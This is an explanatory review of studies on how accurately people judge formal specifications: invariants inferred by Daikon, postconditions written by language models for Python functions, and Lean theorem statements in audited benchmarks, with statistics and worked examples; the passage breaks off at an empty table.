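Staats and colleagues looked for patterns among the incorrect invariants that more than 80% of students tended to misjudge. One concerned the method `top` in `StackAr`, which returns the item on top of the stack, or null if the stack is empty. Daikon inferred these two postconditions:

```
ensures (this.topOfStack == -1) <==> (\result == null);
ensures (this.topOfStack >= 0) <==> (\result != null);
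```

The value −1 means that the stack is empty, so together the two lines mean that `top` returns null exactly when the stack is empty. This is false, because a caller can push null onto the stack, and `top` will then return null although the stack is not empty. The two lines seem to match the code, and to see the error a reader has to think about a different method from the one the invariant describes.

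Another example is an incorrect invariant for a `Matrix` constructor that stores the array it receives. The invariant is that the stored and received arrays have equal elements. It is false because `pairwiseEqual`, the helper function that compares them, returns false if both arrays are null. The invariant looks trivially true because the two arrays are the same, and although students had the function's code on paper, its name gave them little reason to look it up. A reader who understands the program perfectly can still make this mistake by misunderstanding the notation.

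It's debatable whether both of these should count as errors of judgement. A null item on a stack is unusual but could well occur in practice. Staats and colleagues describe the call that breaks the `Matrix` invariant as valid but nonsensical. A student who accepted that invariant would have been wrong by the study's definition, but the mistake would rarely matter.

### What failed to predict the errors

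Staats and colleagues expected students to do better on smaller, simpler programs, but none of the comparisons at Kyungpook was significant. `StackAr` has 35 statements, and the other two classes have at least 110. The comparison closest to significance (p = 0.06) went in the opposite direction, with students catching 60% of the incorrect invariants for `Matrix` and 41% for `StackAr`. The KAIST groups were too small for a significance test.

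The researchers also looked for correlations with the length of each invariant, the operators and variables in it, and the students' grades, years of programming and confidence that they understood invariants. No correlation exceeded 0.3, and none was consistent across the classes and universities. Combining the factors in regressions did not help.

The null result is more convincing for the features of the invariants than for the students' experience, because there were hundreds of invariants but only 30 students. With 30 people, an observed correlation of 0.3 is compatible with a true one of anywhere from about zero to 0.6, so experience could matter a good deal without showing up here. The examples above suggest a reason for the null result on features. The postconditions for `top` are short and use only simple operators, but they are hard to judge because of a case they don't mention.

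Staats and colleagues also expected most invariants to be either easy for nearly everyone or hard for nearly everyone. Many were easy, and in some groups every student got more than half of the correct invariants right. But the rest were spread over the whole range of difficulty, and no group had more than six that everyone got wrong. So a tool can't solve the problem by leaving out one troublesome kind of invariant.

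To check that some invariants really are harder than others, Staats and colleagues tested whether the invariants that few students got right were the ones that only the best students got right. This was true in 10 of 12 comparisons, which they take as a sign that future work could find out what makes an invariant hard.

The test doesn't show that some invariants are harder than others, because the same pattern would appear if all were equally hard. Three KAIST students caught 97%, 40% and 30% of the incorrect `StackAr` invariants. If those were their chances on every incorrect invariant, then whenever only one student caught an invariant, it would be the best student about 96% of the time. The correlation for this group was 1.0, but there was no correlation for the correct `StackAr` invariants, on which the same students scored almost identically. Some invariants probably are harder than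 others, as the `top` example suggests, but the researchers' own reading of the invariants is better evidence for that.

### Why the two studies disagree

Staats and colleagues present their results as contradicting Nimmer and Ernst. (They report 33 participants for the earlier study, the number in a draft by Nimmer and Ernst, but the published version has 41.) The conflict is smaller than it looks, because the participants had different tasks. A person using ESC/Java reads a warning about a particular annotation and decides what to do about it, while a person without the tool has to notice that something is wrong.

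The two studies also measured different things. Nimmer and Ernst asked participants whether removing wrong annotations was easy, and checked which annotations remained at the end of the hour. They did not score how well participants judged individual annotations before seeing the checker's output. Their study shows that people can clean up a flawed specification with a checker's help, but it was not designed to test whether they can recognize that a specification is flawed.

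In the earlier study, participants with ESC/Java could make a false postcondition true by forbidding the inputs that break it. For example, Nimmer and Ernst print an annotated version of `StackAr` in which `topAndPop` returns null exactly when the stack was empty. Staats and colleagues count almost the same condition as incorrect for `top`. The condition holds in Nimmer and Ernst's version because other annotations keep null off the stack, which requires a precondition on the method that pushes items. The Korean students, by contrast, had to judge a postcondition against every input that the code accepts.

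The checker is the most likely reason for the different results, but no one has tested this by giving the same invariants to people with and without a checker. The studies also differed in their participants and working conditions. Nimmer and Ernst's participants had programmed for an average of almost 12 years, and they had a computer and an hour to work on each class.

### How sure the labels are

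Staats and colleagues had hoped to use a checker to establish which invariants were correct, but they tried about ten tools and could not get any to work on their material. Instead they tried to violate each invariant, first with 100,000 random tests and then with their own test programs, which ran for 24 hours. Three of the researchers then examined the remaining invariants by hand. The team counted an invariant as correct if no one found a violation.

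This makes the "incorrect" labels certain, since each of those invariants has a counterexample, but leaves the "correct" labels slightly doubtful. A student who found a counterexample that the researchers had missed would have been marked wrong. Such cases could raise the error rate only for invariants labeled correct, so they can't explain why students did worse on the incorrect ones, and the true gap may be slightly wider.

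### Reducing the number of wrong suggestions

Staats and colleagues recommend that tools explain why they propose each invariant and filter out more of the false ones before people read them. *Feedback-Driven Dynamic Invariant Discovery* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2014) takes the second approach. It turns the invariants Daikon suggests into assertions and improves them with symbolic execution, which explores a program's paths using symbols in place of particular inputs.

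Such a filter gives people fewer false invariants to catch, which may help Daikon's users more than any training. It could also make the remaining ones harder to spot. Ordinary tests already eliminate invariants that fail in everyday use, so the false ones that get past a stronger filter will tend to fail only in odd cases, such as a null on the stack.

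## Judging assertions written by language models

A language model can write a condition from an English description alone, whereas Daikon needs a running program. In *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023) asked several models to write postconditions for 164 small Python functions from HumanEval, a set of problems for testing how well models write code. They counted a postcondition as correct if a trusted implementation never violated it, over an average of 775 tests per function. Depending on the prompt, 63% to 77% of GPT-4's postconditions were correct, compared with 46% to 56% of GPT-3.5's.

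Kaufman and Murali, working with Endres, tested whether programmers can identify incorrect assertions written by language models. They chose functions for which the models had written at least one correct and one incorrect postcondition, and used one of each per function. They excluded assertions that were trivial, very long or wrong only in their syntax, so the results apply only to assertions that take some thought to judge.

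### Two faults that are easy to miss

The earlier example of an assertion that is both too strong and too weak came from a function called `has_close_elements`, which checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a threshold. The model's assertion is equivalent to this one, in which `ret` is the returned value:

```
if ret:
    assert any(i != j and abs(i - j) < threshold
               for i in numbers for j in numbers)
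```

The condition `i != j` is meant to stop the assertion from comparing a number with itself. But `i` and `j` are values from the list, so the condition also skips two separate entries with the same value, even though they are as close together as two numbers can be.

| Numbers | Threshold | Right answer | Verdict on the right answer | Verdict on the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 2.8, 3.0 | 0.3 | True | accepts | **accepts** |
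| 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 | 0.5 | False | accepts | rejects |
| 2.0, 2.0, 9.0 | 0.5 | True | **rejects** | **accepts** |

Bold marks a wrong verdict. By the study's definition, only the rejection in the last row makes the assertion incorrect; the wrong acceptances make it incomplete. Programmers often use `i` and `j` for positions in a list, and `i != j` would be right if they were positions here, so a reader who recognizes the pattern has little reason to look again.

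The function `common` returns the elements that two lists share, sorted and without repeats. Its two assertions were these:

```
# correct
assert all(i in l1 and i in l2 for i in ret) and ret == sorted(set(ret))

# incorrect
assert ret == sorted([value for value in l1
    if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])
```

The incorrect assertion includes `ret.count(value) == 1`, which appears to handle repeats but counts them in the result instead of the first list. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], but the assertion compares this with [1, 1] and fails.

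If the first list has no repeats, the two assertions accept exactly the same results. The first list has no repeats in either of the two examples in the function's description, so a reader who tries the incorrect assertion on them will find that it passes. This makes it less surprising that participants accepted the two assertions about equally often. Both assertions also accept an empty list when the inputs have elements in common, which is the same omission as in GPT-4's Dafny specification for shared elements.

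### What the programmers got right

About two-thirds of the 86 participants were professional developers, and most had one to ten years of programming experience. Each was supposed to judge ten assertions, half of them incorrect. That should have produced 860 judgements, but the analysis starts from 737, and the researchers don't explain the difference. They then removed 18 answers that took less than 20 seconds.

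Accuracy was 73.9% on correct assertions and 49.0% on incorrect ones, so it was about one and a half times as high on correct assertions. The odds of a right answer were almost three times as high (odds ratio 2.94, p < 0.001).

Kaufman and Murali designed the experiment to study comments and publicly registered their hypotheses about comments in advance. They noticed the gap between correct and incorrect assertions during the analysis, so that finding is exploratory, as are those on time, experience and types of assertion. This hardly weakens the evidence for the gap, which is about seven times its standard error and matches the pattern Staats and colleagues had already found with Daikon's invariants.

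The researchers published separate results for five functions, the three with the largest gaps and the two with the smallest:

| Function | Recognized the correct assertion | Recognized the incorrect assertion |
|---|---|---|
| `common` | 92% | 10% |
| `has_close_elements` | 77% | 18% |
| `match_parens` | 18% | 82% |
| `any_int` | 82% | 75% |
| `choose_num` | 61% | 60% |

Each assertion received so few answers that some of the extreme values are probably due to chance. `match_parens` is a useful exception, because it shows that a correct assertion can look wrong to most readers.

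Participants took 123 seconds on average to reject an incorrect assertion and 97 to accept one. For correct assertions, the time hardly depended on the answer (103 seconds to accept, 108 to reject). Kaufman and Murali conclude that finding errors takes effort and that people often accept plausible assertions quickly. That seems right, but slower readers wouldn't necessarily catch more errors, because someone who already suspects a fault may spend the extra time confirming it. Participants' confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

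Neither programming experience, Python skill, practice with assertions nor use of language models predicted accuracy, but the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. With eight or nine answers per person, luck alone spreads the scores by about 17 percentage points. If true ability varied by 10 points, a real correlation of 0.3 with experience would shrink to about 0.15 in the data, and 86 people are too few to detect that. The sample also provides little evidence about verification specialists, because the researchers recruited ordinary Python programmers.

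The kind of assertion may matter more. Participants did better on assertions that checked a type or equated part of the result with a formula (odds ratios of 2.10 and 2.07). They did somewhat worse on implications and on conditions about individual elements, but the evidence for those two differences is weak (p = 0.05 and 0.07), and the researchers did not correct for testing several categories. Incorrect assertions were slightly more complex than correct ones (average cyclomatic complexity of 4.85 versus 4.28), but complexity did not explain why people missed them.

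The result for equalities is encouraging because Endres and colleagues found that they were also the strongest kind of assertion. Postconditions containing an equality caught an average of 89% of the faulty programs that GPT-3.5 had written for the test, compared with 27% for those containing a type check. If the finding holds up, asking models for equalities could make assertions both stronger and easier to review. But an equality can amount to a second implementation of the function, which may be no easier to review than the code.

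### Do comments help?

A model that writes an assertion will usually explain it too, and an explanation seems an obvious aid to a reviewer. To test this, Kaufman and Murali showed each assertion with one of four kinds of comment or with none. They classified comments by how well they matched the assertion, whether or not the assertion itself was correct. For the correct assertion about `common`, the four comments amounted to this:

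| Comment | What it tells the reader about the result | Compared with the assertion |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | its elements are in both lists, and it is sorted without repeats | the same |
| Over-specified | the same, and each element occurs exactly once in both lists | adds a condition |
| Under-specified | its elements are in both lists, and it is sorted | leaves out the ban on repeats |
| Incorrect | it contains every element the lists share | adds one condition and leaves out others |

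The "incorrect" comment describes well what the function should do, but it is incorrect because the assertion doesn't check that behavior. A reader who believes the comment will think the assertion is more complete than it is.

The researchers had predicted that comments would help, depending on their quality. They found no significant improvement over no comment, even when the comment was exact, but exact comments may still help. The published odds ratios imply accuracy of about 67% with exact comments, compared with 62.7% without comments. By a rough calculation, the true effect could be anything from a drop of about 7 percentage points to a gain of about 16.

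Participants were less accurate with under-specified comments (54.3%) than with exact ones (odds ratio 0.58, p = 0.037). Under-specified comments also made them more confident than no comment did (4.25 out of 5 compared with 3.99, p = 0.005). The accuracy result uses exact comments as its baseline and the confidence result uses no comment, so together they don't show that a vague comment is worse than none. Accuracy differed by 8 points between under-specified comments and no comment, which could be due to chance with about 144 answers in each condition. The accuracy result of p = 0.037 would not remain significant after correcting for comparisons between exact comments and each of the other three kinds, but the confidence result probably would.

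An under-specified comment could plausibly do harm by hiding a fault in the assertion it describes. Suppose that a comment on the faulty `has_close_elements` assertion read "if the result is True, two of the numbers are closer than the threshold". This leaves out the assertion's mistaken requirement that the two numbers differ, so the comment describes a sound assertion instead of the real one. If this were the main cause of the harm, comments should have hurt most on incorrect assertions. Kaufman and Murali found no sign that the effect of comments depended on whether the assertion was correct, but their experiment was too small to settle the question.

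Participants also took longer when there was a comment, about 115 seconds with an exact one compared with 94 without. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, comments saved readers time overall. The difference is probably due to the task, since a reviewer has to check the comment against the assertion and the assertion against the function, and can't simply take the answer from the comment.

### Thinking aloud

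To find out how people reach their verdicts, the researchers asked ten more programmers to talk through the five functions in the table above. Each saw three incorrect assertions and two correct ones, all with exact comments. In 31 of the 50 responses, participants started from the English description or the comment and then confirmed their understanding in the code. They judged the assertions in five ways, often combining several:

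- **Clause comparison:** matching each part of the assertion with a part of the function's description or code.
- **Logic walk-through:** following the data through the assertion step by step.
- **Positive examples:** trying an input and output that the assertion accepts.
- **Negative examples:** trying an input and output that it rejects.
- **Intuition:** deciding that it looks right or wrong without a systematic check.

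Clause comparison works well when a requirement is missing. The function `any_int` returns True if its three arguments are all integers and one of them is the sum of the other two. The incorrect assertion left out the integer requirement, which a reader who checks each requirement will notice. Such an omission can make an assertion too strong. If the assertion equates the result with the sum test alone, it requires True for 1.5, 2.5 and 4.0, where the function correctly returns False.

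Ticking off each requirement against a clause fails when every requirement has a matching clause but one of the clauses means something else. The reader then becomes more confident in an assertion that is wrong. The faulty assertion for `has_close_elements` has a clause for "any two numbers" and one for "closer than the threshold". The one for `common` has clauses for membership in both lists, for order and, apparently, for repeats.

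Trying an example can expose this kind of fault if the reader picks the right one. `choose_num` returns the largest even number between x and y, or −1 if there is none. One participant worked through an assertion that expected −1 only when x is greater than y, and thought it seemed correct. Another tried x = y = 3, where there is no even number to return, and saw that the assertion would fail.

Participants used negative examples in 18 of the 29 cases where they judged an assertion incorrect, but in 14 of those 18 they already suspected a fault and used the example to confirm it. Few looked for a counterexample to an assertion that seemed correct, which is when one would help most. Seven of the 12 responses that involved intuition were wrong, compared with four of the other 38, although people may rely on intuition when an assertion is hard to judge by other means.

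In the think-aloud follow-up, 11 of the 50 responses were wrong and 29 were verdicts of "incorrect". This implies that participants caught 24 of the 30 incorrect assertions (80%) and accepted 15 of the 20 correct ones, showing no acceptance bias. People in the main experiment had caught the same incorrect assertions only about 49% of the time on average. Kaufman and Murali do not discuss this difference.

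Perhaps having to explain a verdict makes people check it properly. But there were only ten volunteers, nine of them had more than five years' experience, and a researcher was listening. Even if every answer is treated as independent, though each person gave several, the true rate behind the 80% could be anywhere from about 61% to 92%. Hurley and colleagues found no clear benefit when they made people draw robot routes before answering, so requiring more work doesn't reliably help. This result justifies a randomized comparison of silent and spoken review, which would be cheap to run.

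### What a review achieves

Participants in the main experiment had a low sensitivity (d′ of about 0.62) and an acceptance bias (c of about −0.33). What this means for a team depends on how many of the assertions are wrong to begin with. Suppose that programmers with the same error rates review 1,000 assertions, of which 100 are incorrect:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct assertions | 665 | 235 | 900 |
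| Incorrect assertions | 51 | 49 | 100 |
| All assertions | 716 | 284 | 1,000 |

Of the 716 accepted assertions, 51 are incorrect, which is the 7% given earlier. Lowering the share of incorrect assertions from 10% to 7% means rejecting 235 correct ones, and five out of six rejections are mistaken.

Telling reviewers to be more suspicious would help only slightly, because their bias towards accepting assertions is a smaller problem than their low sensitivity. With the same sensitivity and no bias, about 6.4% of the accepted assertions would be incorrect. With an equally strong bias towards rejection, reviewers would discard half of the correct assertions, and 5.6% of the accepted ones would still be incorrect.

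If reviewers' mistakes were independent, adding reviewers would help, because each acceptance would multiply the odds that an assertion is incorrect by 0.51 / 0.739, or about 0.69. Reducing the probability that an assertion is incorrect from 10% to below 1% would take seven reviewers who all accept it, and all seven would accept only 12% of correct assertions. Real reviewers would do worse because their mistakes are not independent. For example, nine in ten participants accepted the same faulty assertion for `common`.

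If reviewers matched the think-aloud participants' rates, a single review would reduce the share from 10% to about 3%, which would make it a worthwhile safeguard. The value of review therefore depends heavily on whether those participants' result was due to chance.

The 10% is only an illustration, and the measured error rates of models are mostly higher. Zhang and Zhai (2026), in *POSTCONDBENCH*, tested five models on 420 methods from real Python and Java projects. GPT-5 wrote a correct set of postconditions 48% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 63% of the time. Claude reached 81% with a prompt that contained both the code and its description and explained the notation. Applying Kaufman and Murali's rates to these figures gives a rough idea of what a reviewer would let through:

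| Source of postconditions | Incorrect before review | Incorrect among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, asked for one aspect of a HumanEval function | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4, asked for the whole behaviour | 37% | 29% |
| GPT-5, real projects | 52% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, real projects | 37% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, notation explained | 19% | 14% |

People need not catch all of these errors. Zhang and Zhai examined 50 incorrect sets of assertions from GPT-5 and Claude and found that 54% failed because the model had misused the specification language or its library. Many of these do not run. In 34%, the model had required behaviour that neither the code nor its description supported, a fault that calls for human judgement. If software removed the sets with other faults, the share of Claude's sets that are incorrect would fall from 37% to about 17%, and human review would reduce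 it further to about 12%.

Running assertions on inputs with known outputs can remove still more wrong assertions, and a program can generate many of those inputs. In *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026) asked 24 models for complete preconditions and postconditions on 40 tasks, and no model got every task right. Automatically generated tests exposed some wrong answers that had passed all the researchers' own tests. But Richter and Wehrheim (2025) found in *Beyond Postconditions* that contracts can pass every test and still fail when a verifier checks all possible inputs, so published error rates based on tests may be somewhat too low.

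### Newer models and longer code

The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. Kaufman and Murali argue that this matters little because they studied people, not models. That is fair for how people read assertions, but newer models may make different mistakes. Prasetya and colleagues found that commercial models' wrong answers were often nearly correct. Someone reviewing assertions from better models would see fewer faults, and those that remained might be harder to spot.

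HumanEval functions are short and self-contained, and a single assertion can cover most of what a function does. The methods that Zhang and Zhai collected average 30 lines and often depend on other parts of the project, and their reference contracts contain about four or five postconditions each. Kaufman and Murali expect people to do worse on such code. They are probably right, since a reader would have more to keep in mind, but nobody has measured whether people do worse.

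Longer code also makes weak postconditions more common. Zhang and Zhai counted a set of postconditions as complete if it was correct and rejected all of about two dozen deliberately broken versions of the method. 21% of Claude's sets and 26% of GPT-5's met this standard. When Claude worked from code alone, its sets were complete for 39% of methods under 20 lines and 8% of methods of 40 lines or more. Most of the weak sets the researchers examined constrained the returned value too loosely, for instance by checking only its type or a rough range.

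The 74% and 49% figures do not measure this fault, because an assertion that accepts wrong results still counted as correct. Kaufman and Murali's evidence on weakness comes from participants' ratings of completeness, and they conclude that developers understand completeness intuitively. But the rank correlation between these ratings and the number of bugs an assertion catches was 0.18, which is very low. Participants rated correct assertions as more complete than incorrect ones (2.66 compared with 2.35 on average), but this could simply mean that they gave low ratings to assertions they had already rejected.

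The participants also hadn't written the code or the description. Programmers who asked a model for the function would know what they wanted and might notice an assertion that contradicts it. But they couldn't rely on the code being correct, as the participants could. The experiment included no human-written assertions for comparison, so it can't show whether machine authorship contributed to the errors.

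## Reading theorem statements in proof assistants

When a language model supplies a machine-checked proof along with the code, people are left to judge the theorem statement. Much of the recent work on such statements uses Lean, a proof assistant popular with mathematicians. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, point out that Lean's check of a proof does not guarantee that the formal statement means the same as the informal theorem, or that the informal theorem was right.

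A theorem's conclusion must hold whenever its hypotheses do. An extra hypothesis makes the theorem too weak because it then covers fewer cases, while a missing one makes it too strong and often false, and therefore impossible to prove.

### Conventions hidden in definitions

This Lean statement seems to guarantee that a withdrawal never overdraws an account:

```
theorem no_overdraft (balance amount : ℕ) :
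    0 ≤ balance - amount
```

ℕ stands for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Lean can prove the theorem, but only because its subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero. With a balance of 2 and a withdrawal of 3, `balance - amount` is 0. The statement is true of every pair of natural numbers, so it rules nothing out.

The convention exists because a Lean function must return a value for every input of its type. Where ordinary mathematics has no answer, Lean's library often returns zero. Division by zero gives zero, and so does the real square root of −1. Some harmless-looking statements therefore have unexpected truth values:

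| Statement | In ordinary mathematics | In Lean |
|---|---|---|
| a − b + b = a, for natural numbers | true | false, since 2 − 3 + 3 is 3 |
| 0 ≤ a − b, for natural numbers | false for 2 and 3 | true |
| n / 2 × 2 = n, for natural numbers | true | false for odd n, because division rounds down |
| x / 0 = 0, for real numbers | meaningless | true |

Library definitions can also differ from the usual meaning of a term. Mathematicians normally take "manifold" to imply the Hausdorff property, that any two distinct points have neighbourhoods that don't overlap. According to *h1* (2026), a formal version of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture omitted this property. That made the formal conjecture false, and someone has since proved a counterexample in Lean. Similarly, "ideal" in a textbook exercise on 2×2 matrices means a two-sided ideal, but Lean's `Ideal` only has to be a left ideal,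 and the exercise is false for left ideals. Readers who know the mathematics well may be especially likely to assume the usual meaning without looking up the definition.

### Hypotheses that can't all hold

The second trap makes a theorem provable whatever its conclusion is:

```
theorem anything (n : ℕ) (h : ∀ m : ℕ, m < n) : n = 7
```

The hypothesis `h` requires every natural number, including n itself, to be less than n, so no n satisfies it. An implication holds whenever its condition is false, so Lean will accept a proof of n = 7 and also a proof of n = 8. Verified code could never call a Dafny method with such a precondition, which might alert the method's author, but other proofs don't usually use a theorem in a benchmark.

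Contradictory hypotheses are less obvious in real examples. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a problem about the smallest period of a sequence from CombiBench, a collection of combinatorics problems. The formal version required that no smaller number be a period, without excluding zero. Shifting a sequence by zero places never changes it, so zero is always a period and the hypotheses contradicted each other.

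*Fyan* (Zhao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports another case, in an exercise on permutations. The task is to prove that if two permutations never move the same element, and applying one after the other leaves everything in place, then neither moves anything. The Lean version required exactly one of the two to move each element, instead of at most one. Since each permutation undoes the other, both move the same elements, so the hypotheses can't hold for any nonempty set. A panel of experts had judged this statement correct.

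### No direct experiment

No published controlled experiment appears to have measured how accurately people judge theorem statements, as Kaufman and Murali did for Python assertions.

*LeanSide* (2026), a usability study of a system that checks students' proofs, came fairly close to measuring how well people judge formal statements. It reports 27 two-hour sessions with students who didn't know enough Lean to write a proof. The system translated their work into Lean and then back into English, and each time the researchers asked whether the English version matched what the student had meant. The answers show whether students felt understood, but a student can approve a translation without noticing that it differs from the original. The question also tested how well students read English, not Lean, since they only had to open the Lean code once, with the researchers' help.

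### What audits have found

The indirect evidence comes mostly from audits of benchmarks, the collections of formal statements that researchers use to test automatic provers. miniF2F (2021) contains 488 problems, mainly from mathematics competitions, and ProofNet (2023) contains 371 undergraduate exercises. People wrote the formal statements in both.

In *ReForm* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), six senior doctoral students with Lean experience checked all 859 statements. Two annotators independently compared each statement with the informal problem, and a third, more senior one settled disagreements. Anyone who called a statement incorrect had to explain why in writing.

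Two other teams repaired the same benchmarks. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, compared the formal and informal versions of miniF2F by hand. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) describes three rounds of repairs to ProofNet. In each round, the researchers read every statement, checked whether a prover's proofs relied on flaws they had missed, and searched by machine for counterexamples and contradictory hypotheses.

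| Benchmark | Audit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | Chen and colleagues | 16.4% incorrect |
| miniF2F | Ospanov and colleagues | over 300 statements changed (more than 61%) |
| ProofNet | Chen and colleagues | 38.5% incorrect |
| ProofNet | *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* | 118 entries with mistakes (32%) |

Some mistakes were copying errors. One ProofNet exercise had 11 where the textbook has √11, and required a degree below 80 where the textbook also allows 80.

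The two figures for miniF2F probably differ because the teams used different thresholds for what counts as a fault. Ospanov and colleagues found 16 unprovable statements, 81 that were far easier than the original problem and 88 that were somewhat easier. If these groups don't overlap, the first two make up 20% of the benchmark, which is close to Chen and colleagues' figure. All three make up 38%. The teams may therefore largely agree about the serious faults. Neither percentage is the error rate for formal statements in general.

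Some of the errors had gone uncorrected for years. Ospanov and colleagues corrected miniF2F about four years after its release, though others had already repaired a few statements. Some mistakes may also have arisen later, when people translated the benchmark into a newer version of Lean. The delays were shorter in a project with more active review. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) traces defects in the formalization of a result from quantum complexity theory. One defect lasted 29 days before automated reviewers detected it. An automated reviewer flagged another within a day, but its warning didn't stop the faulty statement from being added.

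Long survival doesn't mean that many readers were fooled. Researchers can run a prover on hundreds of statements without reading any of them.

### Errors that survived a review

*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) is more informative because its statements were checked again after human review. It contains 50 theorems from a leading journal. Its creators formalized and reviewed the statements by hand, then ran three audits with language models and checked the findings themselves. Eleven of the 50 statements (22%) still contained formalization mistakes. In seven other cases, the published theorem itself lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one, and was false as printed, so the informal text isn't always a reliable standard either.

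Of the 50 statements, 22% were faulty after review, though with a sample this small the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 13% to 35%. The 22% is not the reviewers' false acceptance rate, which also depends on how many faulty statements they caught.

Zhao and colleagues' recheck of Chen and colleagues' labels does allow a rough estimate. They took 150 statements that the annotators had passed and 150 that they had rejected. A language model sorted the statements without seeing the labels, and the researchers confirmed each result. They upheld all 150 rejections. The 150 passes divided as follows:

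| Finding | Statements |
|---|---|
| same as the text at a glance | 94 |
| equivalent to the text, but only by an argument | 36 |
| relies on a reading or assumption that the text doesn't state | 12 |
| not equivalent to the text | 8 |

Zhao and colleagues count the last three groups, 56 statements in all, as inconsistent, which overstates the annotators' mistakes. One of the 12 assumes that a vector space is finite-dimensional. The exercise doesn't mention this, but its textbook assumes it throughout, so an annotator who knew the book had good reason to accept the statement. The researchers also stood to benefit from the stricter standard. Their auditing tool was less accurate than simply asking the model for a verdict under the original labels (81% compared with 88%), but more accurate under the new ones (81% compared with 75%).

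The eight statements in the last group are harder to excuse, and they make up 5% of the passes in the sample. If the same share applies to all 636 statements that the annotators passed, they missed about 34 faulty statements and caught 223. Their detection rate would then be about 87%, or between 77% and 93% allowing for chance. This is much better than the 49% that Kaufman and Murali measured, but these annotators were trained, were looking for faults, and worked in pairs with a third person to settle disputes. The 87% is also probably too high, since it leaves out any fault that both the annotators and the recheck missed.

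### Agreement between annotators

If two people label the same statements independently, their disagreements show that at least one of them is sometimes wrong. Many papers use more than one expert but don't report these disagreements. For *SHADOWBENCH* (2026), two experts labelled as "ok" or "reject" every statement that six systems had produced for 178 tasks. Chen and colleagues explain how their annotators settled disagreements, but not how often they disagreed.

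In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026), one expert linked the corresponding parts of a formal and an informal text, and a second expert revised the result. The final version kept about 90% of the original links. This overlap doesn't measure how often the experts would agree if they worked independently, because the second expert could see the first one's answers, and people tend to leave plausible answers alone.

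Raw agreement can also mislead, because two people who approve nearly everything will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement, and pₑ is the share expected if each person kept their own proportion of approvals but assigned them at random.

Published kappas for theorem statements are hard to find, but *Process-Driven Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2024) contains enough to estimate one for a related task. Raters judged whether a model's English version of a Lean theorem and its proof had the same meaning as the original. For one model, Gemini, they approved 80% of the translations on average and agreed on 80%. Assuming there were two raters, both approved 70%, both rejected 10%, and they split on the other 20%. If the splits went equally in both directions, each rater approved 80%, and

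pₑ = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38

If all the splits went the same way, kappa would be 0.41, so the assumption hardly matters. Either value is far below the 0.91 that Greenman and colleagues reached when labelling LTL errors.

The raters did worse on translations by GPT-4o, approving 72.5% on average but agreeing on only 45%. With two raters, this is possible only if each approved every translation the other rejected. The percentages would fit a sample of about 20 translations per model, so these results are rough. The proofs may also have been harder to judge than the statements.

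Kappa can also mislead, because it can be low despite high agreement when nearly all the labels are the same. In a study of another subject, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), experts agreed on 92.6% of labels, yet kappa was only 0.067, because almost everything was correct. A low kappa for a benchmark with few faulty statements would therefore not prove that the annotators were careless. Publishing the full table of who approved what would help.

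### From audits to individual readers

An audit counts only the faults that somebody found. Suppose two annotators work independently and each finds 60 faulty statements, 48 of which are on both lists. The first annotator caught 48 of the second's 60, or 80%. If that is the first annotator's detection rate for all faults, there are about 75 faulty statements in total. The two lists together contain 72, so both annotators missed about three.

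The estimate of 75 assumes that all faults are equally easy to find. If another ten statements contained a fault that both annotators missed, such as subtraction that stops at zero, their lists would not change. The estimate would still be 75, but the real total would be 85 and each annotator would have caught only 71%.

Automatic checks can find some of the faults that readers share. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran such checks on five benchmarks. On FormalMath, which has 5,560 problems, the checks produced 3,250 warnings, 141 of them with a machine-checked demonstration that something was wrong. Most warnings only point to a risky operation, such as a division with no visible guarantee that the divisor isn't zero, and may not be errors. The checks also can't determine whether an ordinary-looking hypothesis is the one the author intended.

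More faults in formal statements come to light over time. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a growing public collection of such statements, reported 291 corrected misformalizations in May 2026. By 2 October, the collection had 3,604 statements and 511 corrected misformalizations, according to *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*.

Auditors can also reject a good statement. Ammanamanchi and colleagues' main example of a missing hypothesis is an exercise about a linear map T on a finite-dimensional space. The exercise is to show that some subspace shares only the zero vector with the null space of T and that T maps this subspace onto the whole range of T. The Lean version is true even though it leaves out finite dimension, which they describe as essential. In any vector space, every subspace has a complement (given the axiom of choice, which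 Lean's library uses), and a complement of the null space has both properties. The Lean theorem is therefore more general than the exercise and implies it.

The repaired benchmarks would make a direct experiment fairly easy to run. They already contain many pairs of a faulty statement and its correction, so researchers could give each reader one randomly chosen statement from each pair and measure both false acceptances and false rejections.

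## Whether machine authorship changes the review

The annotators who checked miniF2F and ProofNet read statements written by people, while the programmers in Kaufman and Murali's experiment read assertions written by language models. The annotators did much better, but the two groups differed in too many other ways for the comparison to show whether machine authorship mattered.

Machine authorship could affect a review in three separate ways:

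- Models may make different mistakes from people, and those mistakes may be easier or harder to notice.
- Readers may judge the same text differently if they believe a machine wrote it. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, but knowing the source could also make readers more suspicious.
- People who ask a model for a specification don't write it themselves, and writing it may help them notice its faults later.

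### Experiments that would separate the effects

| Comparison | What stays the same | What a difference would show |
|---|---|---|
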